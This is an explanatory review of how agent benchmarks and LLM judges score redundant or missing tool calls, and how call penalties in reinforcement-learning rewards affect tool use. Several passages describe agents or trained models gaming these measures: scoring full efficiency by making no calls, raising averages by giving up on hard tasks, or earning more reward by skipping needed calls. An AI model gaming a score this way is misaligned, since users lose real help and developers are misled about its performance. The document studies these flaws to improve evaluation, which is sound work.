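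GPT-5.4-mini handled 28.3 per cent of first requests without calling a tool, compared with between 1.1 and 9.2 per cent for the other agents. It met only 44.3 per cent of the requests it handled without tools. Its success rate on all first requests was 57.6 per cent, which implies about 63 per cent on those where it did call a tool. Skipping tools probably lowered its success rate, but that can't be the only reason it did worse than the other agents, because even 63 per cent is below their overall rates, which were all at least 65 per cent.

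It is harder to say how much the rule on unused tools helped GPT-5.4-mini. The rule applies only when an agent makes no call in the whole dialogue, and *ToolTurns* doesn't give the number of such dialogues. They make up at most 28.3 per cent, the share in which the agent made no call for the first request. If all of those got an automatic 1, the remaining dialogues averaged about 0.58, and the same adjustment for Claude Opus 4.8 gives about 0.59. The rule could therefore account for as much as GPT-5.4-mini's entire lead on efficiency, but it accounts for much less if the agent called a tool later in many of those dialogues.

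### A broken phone catalogue

Problem 140 produced one of the largest differences between the two kinds of score. The user asks about the features of the Samsung Galaxy S23. The agent has three functions, which list phone brands, list a brand's phones and give a phone's details. The brand list is alphabetical and is cut off at Lenovo, so no agent can get Samsung's identifier.

GPT-5.4-mini asked which brand the person had in mind, fetched the list and found that Samsung was missing. It asked whether it should look for Samsung in the list. The person said yes, so it fetched the same list again, got the same result and gave up, advising the person to try again. It did much the same for both follow-up requests, making one more fetch and giving up each time, so it met none of the three requests.

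Claude Opus 4.8 fetched the same list and then guessed at Samsung's identifier. The first guess returned an error. The second returned a series of catalogue numbers for phones, and the model looked up three of them and found a hypothetical device and an iPhone. It told the person that the database wasn't returning reliable Samsung records, and described the Galaxy S23 from its own knowledge. The judge of task success passed it on all three requests.

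These are the aspect scores:

| Aspect (weight) | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness (0.30) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Consistency (0.20) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Relevance (0.20) | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Efficiency (0.20) | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Adaptability (0.10) | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| **Overall** | **0.925** | **0.600** |
| Requests met | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

For GPT-5.4-mini, the sum is 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.925. For Claude Opus 4.8, it is 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.600.

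Efficiency accounts for only 0.05 of the 0.325 gap. Correctness and relevance contribute 0.15 each, and adaptability slightly reduces the gap, so this case is weak evidence against the efficiency aspect specifically. The efficiency scores are still odd, because GPT-5.4-mini fetched an identical list four times in one dialogue, which a rule against repeated calls is meant to discourage, yet scored higher on efficiency than an agent that kept trying something different. The judge may have accepted the repeats as justified retries because the earlier list was incomplete. The wording of the instructions allows this, but nothing suggested that another attempt would return a longer list.

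It is also debatable which agent served the person better. Someone who wants facts only from the shop's own catalogue might prefer an agent that admits it couldn't find the answer to one that fills in missing facts from memory. *ToolTurns* presents the case as illustrating a property of its two measures and does not judge which agent behaved correctly. But a refusal that ends in "try again" isn't much use, because the catalogue will cut off at Lenovo the next time too.

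Such cases were uncommon. GPT-5.4-mini met none of the requests but scored at least 0.9 overall in 63 of its 2,620 dialogues (2.4 per cent).

### Taking efficiency out of the average

*ToolTurns* does not report what happens to the overall scores without efficiency, but its published averages are enough to calculate it. Removing the aspect and dividing what is left by the remaining weight of 0.80 gives

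$$\text{GPT-5.4-mini: } \frac{0.817 - 0.20 \times 0.696}{0.80} \approx 0.847 \qquad \text{Claude Opus 4.8: } \frac{0.809 - 0.20 \times 0.604}{0.80} \approx 0.860$$

Removing efficiency reverses the order of the top two agents and raises the correlation between the overall and success rankings of all nine from 0.23 to about 0.52. Removing consistency, which has the same weight, leaves the order of the nine unchanged.

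The reversal is minor. The gap between the two agents goes from 0.008 in one direction to 0.013 in the other, and *ToolTurns* warns against interpreting small differences in the second decimal place. It matters more that GPT-5.4-mini still ranks second of nine without the efficiency score, although it ranks eighth on success, so other parts of the scoring also overstate its performance.

Relevance is one of them, even though it is the aspect meant to catch missing tool use. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.771 on it, the second-highest score. The relevance instructions give a zero to dialogues with no calls, but otherwise the judge classifies only the calls the agent made, not those it should have made but didn't. An agent that makes one sensible call for the first request and ignores its tools for the next two can therefore get full marks. The efficiency instructions share this weakness, and most of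 the other instructions also favour brevity, because an agent that takes little information from its tools has little to misreport or contradict.

A defender of the efficiency score could reply that it was never meant to be read alone. The judge's instructions for each aspect list the questions to leave to the other aspects, and those for efficiency explicitly exclude whether the agent chose the right tool. On this view, giving full marks for an unused tool keeps an agent from being penalised twice for the same fault. The team also report success beside the aspects and conclude that progress has to be measured by completed requests. A developer who reads the whole table will see GPT-5.4-mini's problem at once.

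That is a fair defence of the table, but it doesn't cover the overall score, which adds the aspects together, so a high mark for efficiency can make up for a low one elsewhere. A company that wants to cut its bills may well look only at the efficiency column, or train a model on it.

The scores also depend on how well the judge applies its instructions. When people scored dialogues on the same five aspects, their agreement with the judge was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.53. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect agreement, and large disagreements count more than small ones. The figure pools all five aspects, so agreement on efficiency alone could be higher or lower. Averaging over 2,620 dialogues should cancel out most random errors, but not a general bias towards short trajectories.

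Agreement on task success was better, at 0.68, but that judge also makes mistakes. In one dialogue, a time-zone tool didn't account for daylight saving. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the correct time, and the judge failed it for contradicting the tool. The judge is also given only the tool results for the current request. If an agent answers a follow-up from an earlier lookup instead of repeating it, the answer can look invented, and the judge may fail the agent.

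But this can't explain GPT-5.4-mini's poor result. Its success rate was the lowest of the nine on the first request, when there are no earlier lookups to reuse. Its rate also fell the least between the first request and the last, by 2.1 points, compared with 6.1 for Claude Opus 4.8.

### Comparing agents that succeed equally often

*ToolSandbox* (2024), a benchmark of agents in conversation, warned about this problem before *ToolTurns*. It counted the turns each model took, but noted that a model can finish early by being confidently wrong, and advised comparing turn counts only between models with similar scores. *MatToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on materials science software, found that agents often stopped early. On tasks with a graphical interface, leading models were wrong 40 to 70 per cent of the time when they declared that they had finished. It therefore reports the number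 of steps both for all runs and for successful runs only.

Following that advice makes the *ToolTurns* results look more sensible. GPT-5.4-mini met 56.3 per cent of requests with 3.6 calls per dialogue, while GPT-4o-mini met 57.0 per cent with 15.6. Gemma 4 met 67.5 per cent with 10.6 calls, and GLM-5.2 met 67.9 per cent with 17.4. In both pairs, the agent that made fewer calls had almost the same success rate and got the better efficiency score.

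GPT-4o-mini's extra calls in the "big game" problem look wasteful. It guessed which game the person meant instead of asking, and gave the date of the wrong one. When the person corrected it, it fetched a list of teams and then made ten calls for games from the 2023 season, although the person wanted this year's. Gemma 4 asked which sport the person meant and met the request with four calls in total.

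*Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) builds the comparison into the measure. Its benchmark, TAE-Bench, has 191 tasks, such as checking an expense claim against a receipt and a company's rules. For each task, people identified the facts and intermediate results an agent might need. A call is effective if it is the first to establish one of these, or if it prepared for a call that did. The effective interaction rate is the share of an agent's calls that were effective, averaged over successful runs only. An agent that does nothing and fails therefore gets no efficiency score, whereas it would get a 1 under the *ToolTurns* instructions.

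Liu and colleagues tested 27 models, including several much newer than those in *ToolTurns*, and found that a model can make few calls and still do well. On the 148 routine tasks, GPT-6 Astra made the fewest calls (14.7 per task), had the highest share of effective calls (81.8 per cent) and tied for the highest success rate (93.2 per cent). Gemini 4 Argon averaged 21.1 calls on those tasks and solved 83.8 per cent of them, while the older Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 48.9 calls and solved 68.9 per cent.

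The two scores can still disagree. On the same routine tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made a third fewer calls than Claude Haiku 5.5, and 74.1 per cent of its calls were effective, compared with 63.2 per cent for Haiku. But Sonnet solved 99 tasks and Haiku solved 115. Sonnet also made far fewer calls on the 95 tasks, routine and otherwise, that both models solved, so its lower call count was not only a result of failing tasks. Making fewer calls may or may not have caused those failures. On the 43 harder tasks, which require the agent to work out a strategy, Sonnet again made fewer calls, but it solved 18 and Haiku solved 11.

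Averaging over successful runs also brings back the survivorship bias described earlier, so an agent can raise its score by doing less. Suppose an agent solves ten easy tasks with 90 per cent of its calls effective and ten hard ones with 50 per cent, for an average of 70 per cent. If it gives up on the hard tasks, they drop out of the average, which rises to 90 per cent even though the success rate has halved.

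Han and colleagues' ride-booking score avoids this problem by giving every failed run a zero and including it in the average. If an agent scored 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.5 on an equal number of hard ones, giving up on the hard tasks would lower its average from 0.70 to 0.45. Han and colleagues still warn that an efficiency measure can lead agents to skip a question that would have helped the user.

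Their score also has trouble comparing successful runs. They showed people pairs of these runs and asked which was more efficient. When the runs differed in the number of messages to the user, the score picked the same one as the person 90.6 per cent of the time. When they differed only in tool calls, it matched the person's choice in 11 of 22 cases, no better than chance. People could judge these pairs with some consistency, since two annotators agreed with each other on 78.3 per cent of them. The annotators could read what each call was for, but the score was based only on the number of calls.

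## Telling a redundant call from a necessary one

An LLM judge can read what each call was for, as the ride-booking annotators could, but it may still fail to identify the redundant ones. Hu and colleagues tested this with RedundancyBench, a set of 200 agent trajectories with more than 8,000 steps. The best detector scored below 30 out of 100.

### How people labelled the steps

The team ran one model, Qwen-3.6-Plus, on τ²-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. They kept the 200 of 278 runs that succeeded. They also inserted some redundant steps, because τ²-bench's fixed set of tools limits the kinds of redundancy that occur naturally.

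Their formal definition is the removal test mentioned earlier. Let Z be 1 if a trajectory τ completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, and let τ₋ₜ be the same trajectory without step t. Step t is redundant if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau_{-t}) = 1$$

Taken literally, this definition counts too many calls as redundant. If you delete any one of the dentist assistant's four calendar reads, the other three still supply the time, so all four count as redundant even though the assistant needed one. Even if the assistant read the calendar only once, that read would count as redundant. The definition keeps every later step unchanged when a call is deleted, so the reminder is still set for the right day without the read that made it possible.

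Iskandar, in *Eta Given Delta*, asks instead whether the agent would be less accurate if it didn't have the tool at all. The single calendar read counts as necessary under this test, because an assistant with no calendar couldn't have found the time. But an LLM judge has to decide each case, so the test depends on the ability that RedundancyBench measures.

Hu and colleagues' annotators worked from a more practical guide, which lists four types of redundant call:

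- An abnormal call fails for an outside reason, such as a network error.
- A duplicated call has the same tool, arguments and output as an earlier one.
- An incorrect call is irrelevant to the task or can't run properly, such as looking up a customer before the agent has the customer's ID.
- An exploratory call is part of the search for a solution but doesn't directly contribute to it. In the guide's example, the customer wants to cancel flight FA-1003 and the agent looks up FA-1002 as well.

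A program drafted the labels by marking calls that repeated an earlier call and result, calls missing from τ²-bench's list of correct actions, and steps with error messages such as "Network timeout". Six experts in AI agents then corrected the draft and checked one another's work. They needed about an hour per trajectory and found the decisions difficult even with the guide.

The guide also required annotators to use the label "redundant" whenever they were uncertain, and whenever a single step contained one necessary call and one redundant one.

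### How well models found them

Three models tried to reproduce the labels. Each saw either one step at a time, a step with the three before and after it, or the whole run. Their score is the F1 score, averaged over runs:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of flagged steps that are redundant, and recall is the share of redundant steps that the model flags. Suppose a run has four redundant calls, and a model flags ten calls, including two of those four. Its precision is 0.2, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is about 0.29. The best result in the table below is roughly the same, at about 29 on the table's 100-point scale.

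| Model | One step | Seven steps | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 24.3 | 28.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2 | 24.9 | 22.9 |
| GPT-4o | 11.5 | 20.5 | 13.4 |

The GPT-5.4 averages are recalculated here because the ones Hu and colleagues give (4.3, 15.1 and 16.7) don't match their own results for the airline, the shop and the phone company. They therefore name DeepSeek's 24.9 as the best score and conclude that too much context makes detection worse. With the corrected averages, that conclusion holds for DeepSeek and GPT-4o, but GPT-5.4 did best when it saw the whole run.

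All three models predictably did badly when shown one step at a time, since a model given only the fourth calendar read has no information about the first three.

Scores also varied widely by domain. When given the whole run, GPT-5.4 scored 57.3 on the phone company, 21.0 on the airline and 8.0 on the shop. The scoring may explain part of this gap, because F1 is undefined for a run without redundant steps. If such runs count as zero, even a perfect detector would lose marks on them.

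The models typically erred by flagging necessary steps as redundant. Hu and colleagues think the models failed to recognise how later steps depended on earlier ones. The prompts probably contributed too, since they included the instruction "Mark the suspicious ones as redundant". A developer who penalised every flagged call would often penalise calls the agent needed.

The models were better at judging whether a run contained any redundant step. GPT-5.4 answered correctly about 72 per cent of the time when given the whole run. But a model can answer correctly while flagging the wrong step, so its judgement of the whole run is a poor guide to which calls an agent should drop.

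Giving the model τ²-bench's list of correct actions also helped, raising GPT-4o's whole-run score on the airline runs from 12.5 to 24.4. Part of that gain arises because the same list was used in producing the labels. Most real tasks also don't come with such a list.

### How working evaluators word the rule

The evaluators that developers use don't share a definition of redundancy. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 3,414 questions about Chinese law, using LLM judges that look for 27 kinds of error. One of these, the tool-call error, includes both "Repeated calls with identical tool and parameters" and failing to switch tools or stop after three or more unsuccessful attempts with the same query. These two criteria don't fit together well, since the first counts a second identical call as an error, while the other seems to allow three attempts.

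The judge also receives the usage rules for the agent's tools. Under these rules, the agent may reword a legal search once if the results are poor. After that, it has to try a web search or answer with what it has.

The same judging instruction covers missing calls, so it can penalise an agent for doing too little. However, the judge applies it only to runs with at least one tool call. An agent that never looks up the law therefore can't get a tool-call error, much as an agent in *ToolTurns* gets full marks for efficiency if it makes no tool calls.

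Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Bench*, use more detailed wording for agents that handle phone calls about flights, staff matters and IT problems. Their judge rates how well each conversation moves forward, and has separate lists of what does and doesn't count as a fault. These are the main entries for unnecessary tool calls:

| Counts as a fault | Does not count |
|---|---|
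| Repeating a call after it succeeded, with no new user input or error in between | Retrying after an error "with corrected parameters" |
| Calling a tool with required details missing | Calling the same tool with different parameters |
| Looking up information an earlier result already contained | A call that fails unexpectedly |
| Verifying something an earlier result "already confirmed" | A call that follows the agent's standard instructions |

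A similar list covers repeated statements. The agent shouldn't tell the caller the same flight time in two turns unless the caller asks to hear it again. It may read back a detail once to check it, give one recap at the end, and repeat a question when speech recognition has garbled the answer. If the caller keeps disputing a policy, the agent may explain it again, but not in exactly the same words each time.

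The judge rates each kind of fault from 3 (no problem) to 1 (a clear problem). A single harmless extra call gets a 2, and three or more unnecessary calls get a 1. The rating for two unnecessary calls is unclear, because the general scale gives a 1 for "multiple instances" of a fault. A conversation with one or two minor faults, such as a single needless lookup, still passes.

The judge agreed with human raters slightly better than the raters agreed with each other. On the three-level rating for the whole conversation, the weighted kappa was 0.845 between judge and human and 0.769 between two humans. On whether a conversation should pass, the figures were 0.664 and 0.553. These results look far better than those on RedundancyBench, where the task is to identify the wasted step, which is harder than rating a conversation. The ratings also combine unnecessary calls with repeated statements,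 forgotten information and poor questions, so they don't show how well the judge recognises unnecessary calls alone.

Combining these faults helps catch agents that do too little. The judge penalises an agent for failing to ask for a detail it needs, or for asking the caller several questions when one lookup would have answered them. Of the seven systems that convert speech to text, pass it to a language model and read out the reply, the one using GPT-5.4-mini scored lowest on this measure, although that model had the best efficiency score in *ToolTurns*. The two benchmarks differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the wording caused the difference.

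The simplest of these evaluators is MLflow's *ToolCallEfficiency Judge*, part of a software package for testing AI applications. It looks for calls with "the same or similar arguments", answers yes or no, and explains its answer. Its documentation lists no exemptions. A run with one repeated call gets the same "no" as a run with twenty, so a developer has to read the explanation to tell them apart. The judge requires at least one tool call in the run, so an agent that makes none can't get a "yes".

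Splunk's *Agent Efficiency* evaluator also gives a yes-or-no verdict, but to pass, an agent must resolve everything the user asked for as well as avoid redundant calls and questions. An agent that makes no tool calls therefore fails unless it can answer without them. The drawback is that a failing verdict doesn't distinguish a wasted lookup from an unanswered question.

### Four hard cases

Consider four calls that an agent might reasonably make:

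1. A lookup times out, and the agent sends the same query again.
2. The agent looks up a share price, then looks it up again ten minutes later.
3. Before paying an invoice, the agent checks the bank account number from the supplier's email against the company's own records.
4. The agent rewords a search and gets the same page as before.

The table shows the verdicts that follow from reading each evaluator's wording literally. A real judge might be more lenient, especially MLflow's, because its wording leaves the model the most room for interpretation.

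| Case | Hu and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Bogavelli and colleagues | MLflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry after a timeout | First call redundant, retry necessary | Fault | No fault | Fault |
| Same price, ten minutes later | Redundant if the price hasn't moved | Fault | Fault, unless the user has spoken since | Fault |
| Second source before a payment | Redundant if the sources agree | No fault | Fault, unless the agent's instructions require it | No fault |
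| Reworded search, same page | Redundant | No fault the first time | No fault, unless the first page had the answer | Fault |

Retrying a lookup after a timeout is ordinary engineering practice. Amazon Web Services recommends up to two or three retries for temporary failures, with growing pauses between them. An agent that followed this advice would make a tool-call error under Zhou and colleagues' wording, and their benchmark would record it as a hallucination. Bogavelli and colleagues' wording is better here because it forbids repeating a call only if the call has already succeeded. But their exemption for retries mentions corrected parameters, and a timeout gives the agent nothing to correct.

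Repeating the share price lookup is penalised most harshly, although a price can easily move in ten minutes. The wording makes more sense in the settings it was written for, because a statute won't change during a conversation and a flight booking usually won't unless the agent changes it. *ToolTurns* does exempt functions whose data is likely to change. Under Hu and colleagues' guide, the label depends on whether the price happened to move, so two agents that made the same decision could get different labels.

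The check before the payment shows that judging a call by its result can be expensive. Suppose one supplier email in 500 contains a fraudulent account number, the average invoice is £5,000, and the check always catches the fraud. Each check then saves £10 on average and might cost a penny. But in 499 of 500 runs, the two sources agree and the task would succeed without the check. An agent that never checks would look slightly more efficient in those runs, but would send £5,000 to a fraudster in the remaining one.

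Bogavelli and colleagues' wording also discourages this check, because an earlier result already supplied the number. A company can avoid the problem by writing the check into the agent's instructions, which their exemption covers, but only if it thought of the check in advance.

The reworded search should count as redundant if the first page contained the answer. If it didn't, rewording was sensible, but getting the same page again is a good reason to try something else. Zhou and colleagues' limit of one rewording fits this well. MLflow's phrase "similar arguments" covers both situations, so the judge has to tell them apart itself.

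### Would exact matching be safer?

Since models are so poor at picking out redundant steps, a fixed rule in code looks attractive. A program can flag any call whose tool and arguments match an earlier one, and show both calls. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time it checks the same calls. It would correctly flag the dentist assistant's three extra calendar reads.

In hard cases, a rule that flags identical calls would penalise a reasonable retry or second price lookup, but miss a reworded search even when the first search had already found the answer. An agent could also avoid the rule with a trivial change, such as asking for eleven results instead of ten.

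Exact matching penalises polling especially heavily. Docs.rs' *trace analyzer.rs*, published code for detecting waste in agent runs, scores a run by dividing useful calls by total calls. If it counted 29 of the 30 checks for an earlier dental slot as redundant, the score would be 1/30, or about 0.03. An assistant that never checks the clinic's page scores 1, because the code gives full marks when there are no calls. A score computed by a program instead of a judge can therefore still reward an idle agent.

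Comparing the results as well as the arguments helps a little, and the program behind RedundancyBench's first draft did this. A successful retry no longer counts as a duplicate of the call that timed out, nor does a price check that returns a new price. But every check of a clinic's page that finds no earlier slot still counts as a duplicate. If the page shows the current time, no two results will match, and the program won't flag even thirty checks in a minute.

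Exact matching requires judgement because the programmer must decide in advance which arguments matter, whether results count and how long an old result stays valid. Other people can inspect these decisions, but the programmer has to make them without knowing what the agent will be asked to do.

Another form of exact matching compares the run with a list of expected calls. MLflow offers this as an option in a separate judge that checks whether an agent made the correct calls. Unlike a search for duplicates, this comparison catches missing calls. But the number of calls must also match, so if the list has two calls and the agent makes a third to retry one that timed out, the agent fails.

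A narrower rule could avoid some of these false alarms by flagging a repeated call only if the earlier one succeeded, the agent has changed nothing since, and the earlier result is still fresh. A developer might treat a statute as fresh for a day and a share price as fresh for a few seconds. The rule would allow the retry, the second price lookup and polling at sensible intervals, but would still flag four calendar reads in a row. A judge would still have to decide whether a reworded search was worthwhile or a second check on a payment was justified.

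A developer can also handle repeats without penalising the agent. AWS's *Implement intelligent caching and failure handling for tool results* recommends saving results and reusing them when an agent makes an "identical or equivalent" call. The dentist assistant could then request the calendar four times with only one lookup, though the model would still have to read each copy. Wrongly treating two price lookups as duplicates is more serious in a cache than in a scoring program, because the agent may trade on a ten-minute-old price instead of just losing a few marks.

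## When the number of calls enters the training reward

When an evaluator wrongly flags a necessary call, the agent loses a few marks. If the evaluator's rule is also used in training, the model may stop making that kind of call. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and a program gives each attempt a score called the reward. Training then adjusts the model to make it more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts.

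The usual reward is a plain success score, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so extra calls cost the model nothing. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, write down when calling a tool pays:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{tool}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no tool}) > \frac{\lambda}{R}\,\Delta C$$

The left side is how much the tool improves the chance of a correct answer. On the right, ΔC is the extra cost of using the tool, R is the reward for a correct answer, and λ is how heavily training weighs cost. If training ignores cost, λ is 0, and even an improvement of a hundredth of a percentage point justifies a call. This may be one reason trained models over-search.

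Zeng and colleagues tracked how often models called a Python interpreter while learning to solve competition maths problems. With a reward only for correct answers, the model Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult US school competition, rose from 10 to 40 per cent over its whole training, so some of the extra calls may have helped.

### What a model can do without the tool

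To identify unnecessary calls, the team had to know which problems each model could solve without tools. They had each model answer every problem 1,024 times without tools and recorded the share of correct answers. For a problem the model solves 80 per cent of the time, this estimate will usually be within 2.5 percentage points of the true rate, whereas an estimate from only eight attempts could be off by 28 points.

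The team then gave the models the interpreter and counted their calls. A model that judged its own ability well would call the tool less on problems it could already solve, but the number of calls had no consistent relationship with how often a model solved a problem unaided. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls even on problems it solved more than 90 per cent of the time unaided, but often made none on problems it solved less than 20 per cent of the time. On problems it solved more than about 80 per cent of the time unaided, having the tool made its answers worse.

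Zeng and colleagues suggest that models overuse tools because they misjudge what they know (a "knowledge epistemic illusion") and because training rewards only correctness. The two explanations fit together fairly well. The reward can explain calls that make no difference, but it should weakly discourage calls that make answers worse, which misjudgement could explain. The evidence for misjudgement is indirect, though, since a model might call a tool out of habit on a problem it would recognise as easy if asked.

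The remedy for misjudgement uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour one over the other. In each pair, the preferred response reached the correct answer with few calls, often none or one, while the other made many. Calls fell by 23 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 83 per cent for a larger model, ReTool-32B, while average accuracy rose by 1 and 3 per cent respectively. Although Qwen3-8B improved on school word problems and the 2025 AIME, it fell from 43.3 to 33.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so this drop amounts to three problems.

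The other remedy changes the reward so that a correct answer earns 1 minus 0.05 for each call, and a wrong answer earns −1 however many calls the model made. The team first trained two models on correctness alone, then continued training them with this reward. The table shows the models' accuracy, with the average number of calls in brackets. GSM8K is the set of school word problems.

| Model and test | Correctness only | With the penalty |
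|---|---|---|
| 7B, GSM8K | 92.3% (2.2) | 92.4% (0.3) |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 40.0% (4.5) | 35.8% (2.3) |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 23.3% (8.6) | 24.2% (2.5) |
| 32B, GSM8K | 94.1% (0.5) | 94.9% (0.1) |
| 32B, AIME 2024 | 56.9% (3.2) | 59.2% (1.5) |
| 32B, AIME 2025 | 54.7% (4.1) | 53.3% (1.7) |

The 7B model made two-thirds fewer calls and lost about one point of accuracy on average, so most of the calls it had learned to make added little accuracy. The saving may depend on the training settings, because the same model still averaged 4.7 to 5.1 calls in further runs that varied how it sampled its attempts. All of these tests also involve maths and a Python interpreter. A model can often do a sum without a tool, but it has to look up information such as the time of someone's dentist appointment.

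### Subtracting and multiplying

The way a penalty combines with the reward can decide whether a model keeps using a useful tool. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of some questions correctly with four searches and 45 per cent with none, and the penalty is 0.1 per search. If training subtracts the penalty from the reward, the average reward is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 with searching and 0.45 without. The model learns not to search, and its accuracy falls by 35 percentage points. If training instead multiplies the reward for answers that used four searches by 0.6, the average reward with searching is 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the model keeps searching.

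Both methods take 0.4 off the reward for a correct answer that used four searches. But subtraction also penalises searches in failed attempts, so the model can raise its reward by failing with fewer searches. Multiplication gives every wrong answer a reward of 0. The difference is greatest on hard questions, where most attempts fail. In the table, the accuracies for easy and hard questions are also invented, and each pair of rewards lists the reward for four searches first, then for none.

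| Question | Accuracy with four searches | Accuracy with none | Subtracting | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 90% | 0.55 or 0.90 | 0.57 or 0.90 |
| Medium | 80% | 45% | 0.40 or 0.45 | 0.48 or 0.45 |
| Hard | 30% | 5% | −0.10 or 0.05 | 0.18 or 0.05 |

Both methods teach the model to skip the searches on easy questions, where they add little, but only multiplication keeps the model searching on medium and hard questions.

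Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OTC*, saw the problem with adding separate terms in practice. When they added a reward for economy to the reward for correctness, the model earned more by calling fewer tools without getting the answer right. Their method multiplies instead. If an attempt makes m calls, and the cheapest correct attempt at the same question made n, the reward is

$$\text{correct} \times \sin\left(\frac{m\pi}{m+n}\right)$$

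where "correct" is 1 or 0. An attempt that matches the cheapest one gets the full reward. If the cheapest used one search, a correct attempt with three gets 0.71.

A different formula applies when a correct attempt made no calls. A model that is right 45 per cent of the time without searching will soon produce such an attempt. In the search experiments, this formula gives a correct answer with four searches a reward of 0.5. On the medium question above, searching then earns 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40, less than the 0.45 for not searching, so the model learns to stop searching after all. With a multiplied reward, the model keeps making useful searches only if the multiplier is high enough, which here means above 0.45/0.80, or about 0.56.

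With Qwen2.5-7B, *OTC* cut searches on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine several facts, from 3.7 to 1.0 per question, while accuracy fell from 38.0 to 36.6 per cent. That 73 per cent reduction was the largest in the first version of the paper. The later version, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, gives a maximum of 68.3 per cent. On Bamboogle, a smaller test of the same kind, searches dropped from 3.6 to 0.8 and accuracy fell from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent, a loss of eight questions out of 64. A variant that scores each attempt separately averaged 1.8 searches on Bamboogle and got 39.1 per cent.

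Wang and colleagues also propose a measure called tool productivity, the number of correct answers per tool call. In a preliminary test on the 2024 AIME, tool productivity rose from 13.4 to 33.3 (with accuracy counted in percentage points), while accuracy fell from 26.7 to 20.0 per cent. A model that made almost no calls could score in the thousands by guessing some answers correctly.

Zeng and colleagues' penalty applies only to correct answers, so it works like multiplication even though it is written as subtraction. Adding 1 to every reward makes a wrong answer worth 0 and a correct one worth 2 minus 0.05 per call, without changing which attempts score best. Four calls therefore reduce the value of a correct answer by only 10 per cent. On the medium question, searching would earn 0.80 × 1.8 = 1.44, against 0.90 for not searching.

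Subtraction can also work if some calls are exempt from the penalty. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) penalises only calls above a budget based on a reference solution. If the budget for the medium question were four searches, searching would earn the full 0.80. A separate reward for making the expected calls discourages the model from skipping them. On tasks that need no tools, the model gets 1 for making no calls and 0 otherwise.

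### What fell from 98 to 2 per cent

Many of these methods build on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts the same question several times and training encourages the attempts that score above the group's average. In *Act Wisely*, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue that a single reward combining correctness with a penalty for calls is hard to tune. A large penalty suppresses calls the model needs, while a small one has almost no effect because right and wrong answers differ much more in reward.

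One training method computes separate signals for accuracy and economy. The accuracy signal compares all the attempts. The economy signal compares correct attempts only with each other, giving each a reward of 1/(T + 1) for T calls, and has 0.15 times the weight. Suppose two of sixteen attempts are correct, one with no calls and one with three. The accuracy signal is about +2.65 for each correct attempt and −0.38 for each wrong one. The economy signal adds 0.15 to the correct attempt with no calls and subtracts 0.15 from the one with three, leaving them at 2.80 and 2.50. Training still strongly encourages the attempt with three calls, and a wrong attempt gains nothing by making fewer calls.

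The Alibaba team used this method to train Metis, a model that answers questions about images and can run code or search the web. Yan and colleagues report that tool invocations fell from 98 per cent, for a model trained with ordinary GRPO, to 2 per cent. They also describe these as redundant invocations, but the figures appear to be the share of questions on which a model used tools, not the share of calls that were redundant. They give these figures as an example and put the general reduction at over 90 per cent.

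Most of the missing calls were probably unnecessary, since Metis also did better than the GRPO model on all five tests in a direct comparison. On questions about scientific charts, for example, its accuracy was 54.1 per cent, against 51.0 for the GRPO model. But when the team raised the weight of the economy signal from 0.15 to 0.20, accuracy fell on all five tests, by 3.7 points on one of them. They attribute this to the model avoiding tools it needed, which is plausible, but they report only accuracy at each weight, not the number of calls.

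### When models stop making calls they need

The most extreme case comes from *CARE-PO*, which retrained several models with the *OTC* reward to compare it with its own. After 300 training steps, a model with 27 billion parameters averaged one call per hundred attempts. *OTC* bases its target on the correct attempt with the fewest calls, so the target can fall as the model makes fewer calls. Once no attempt in a group includes a call, the group also contains no evidence that a call would have helped.

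Smaller models didn't collapse this way, but a 4-billion-parameter model still lost a lot of accuracy. On HotpotQA, its calls fell from 2.9 to 0.8 per question and its accuracy from 45.2 to 30.6 per cent. The team that ran this test was promoting a rival method and had little incentive to tune *OTC* well, though *OTC*'s inventors had found losses too. But when *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains models to check scientific claims, added the *OTC* economy term, calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per example and accuracy rose by 4 to 5 points on two tests.

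One response is to relax the penalty on hard questions. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, measure difficulty, d, as the share of attempts at a question that fail. They multiply the reward by

$$d + (1-d)\,\varepsilon$$

where ε is a discount for calls beyond those in the cheapest correct attempt. If ε is 0.6, an attempt keeps 96 per cent of its reward when nine in ten attempts fail, but only 64 per cent when one in ten fails.

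However, a low failure rate can be misleading. An assistant with a calendar would nearly always find the time of a dentist appointment, so the question would look easy even though the lookup is essential. Chen and colleagues address this by blocking tools in at least two of every sixteen attempts. The blocked attempts would fail on the dentist question, so the correct attempt with the fewest calls would still include one calendar read, and only further reads would lower the reward.

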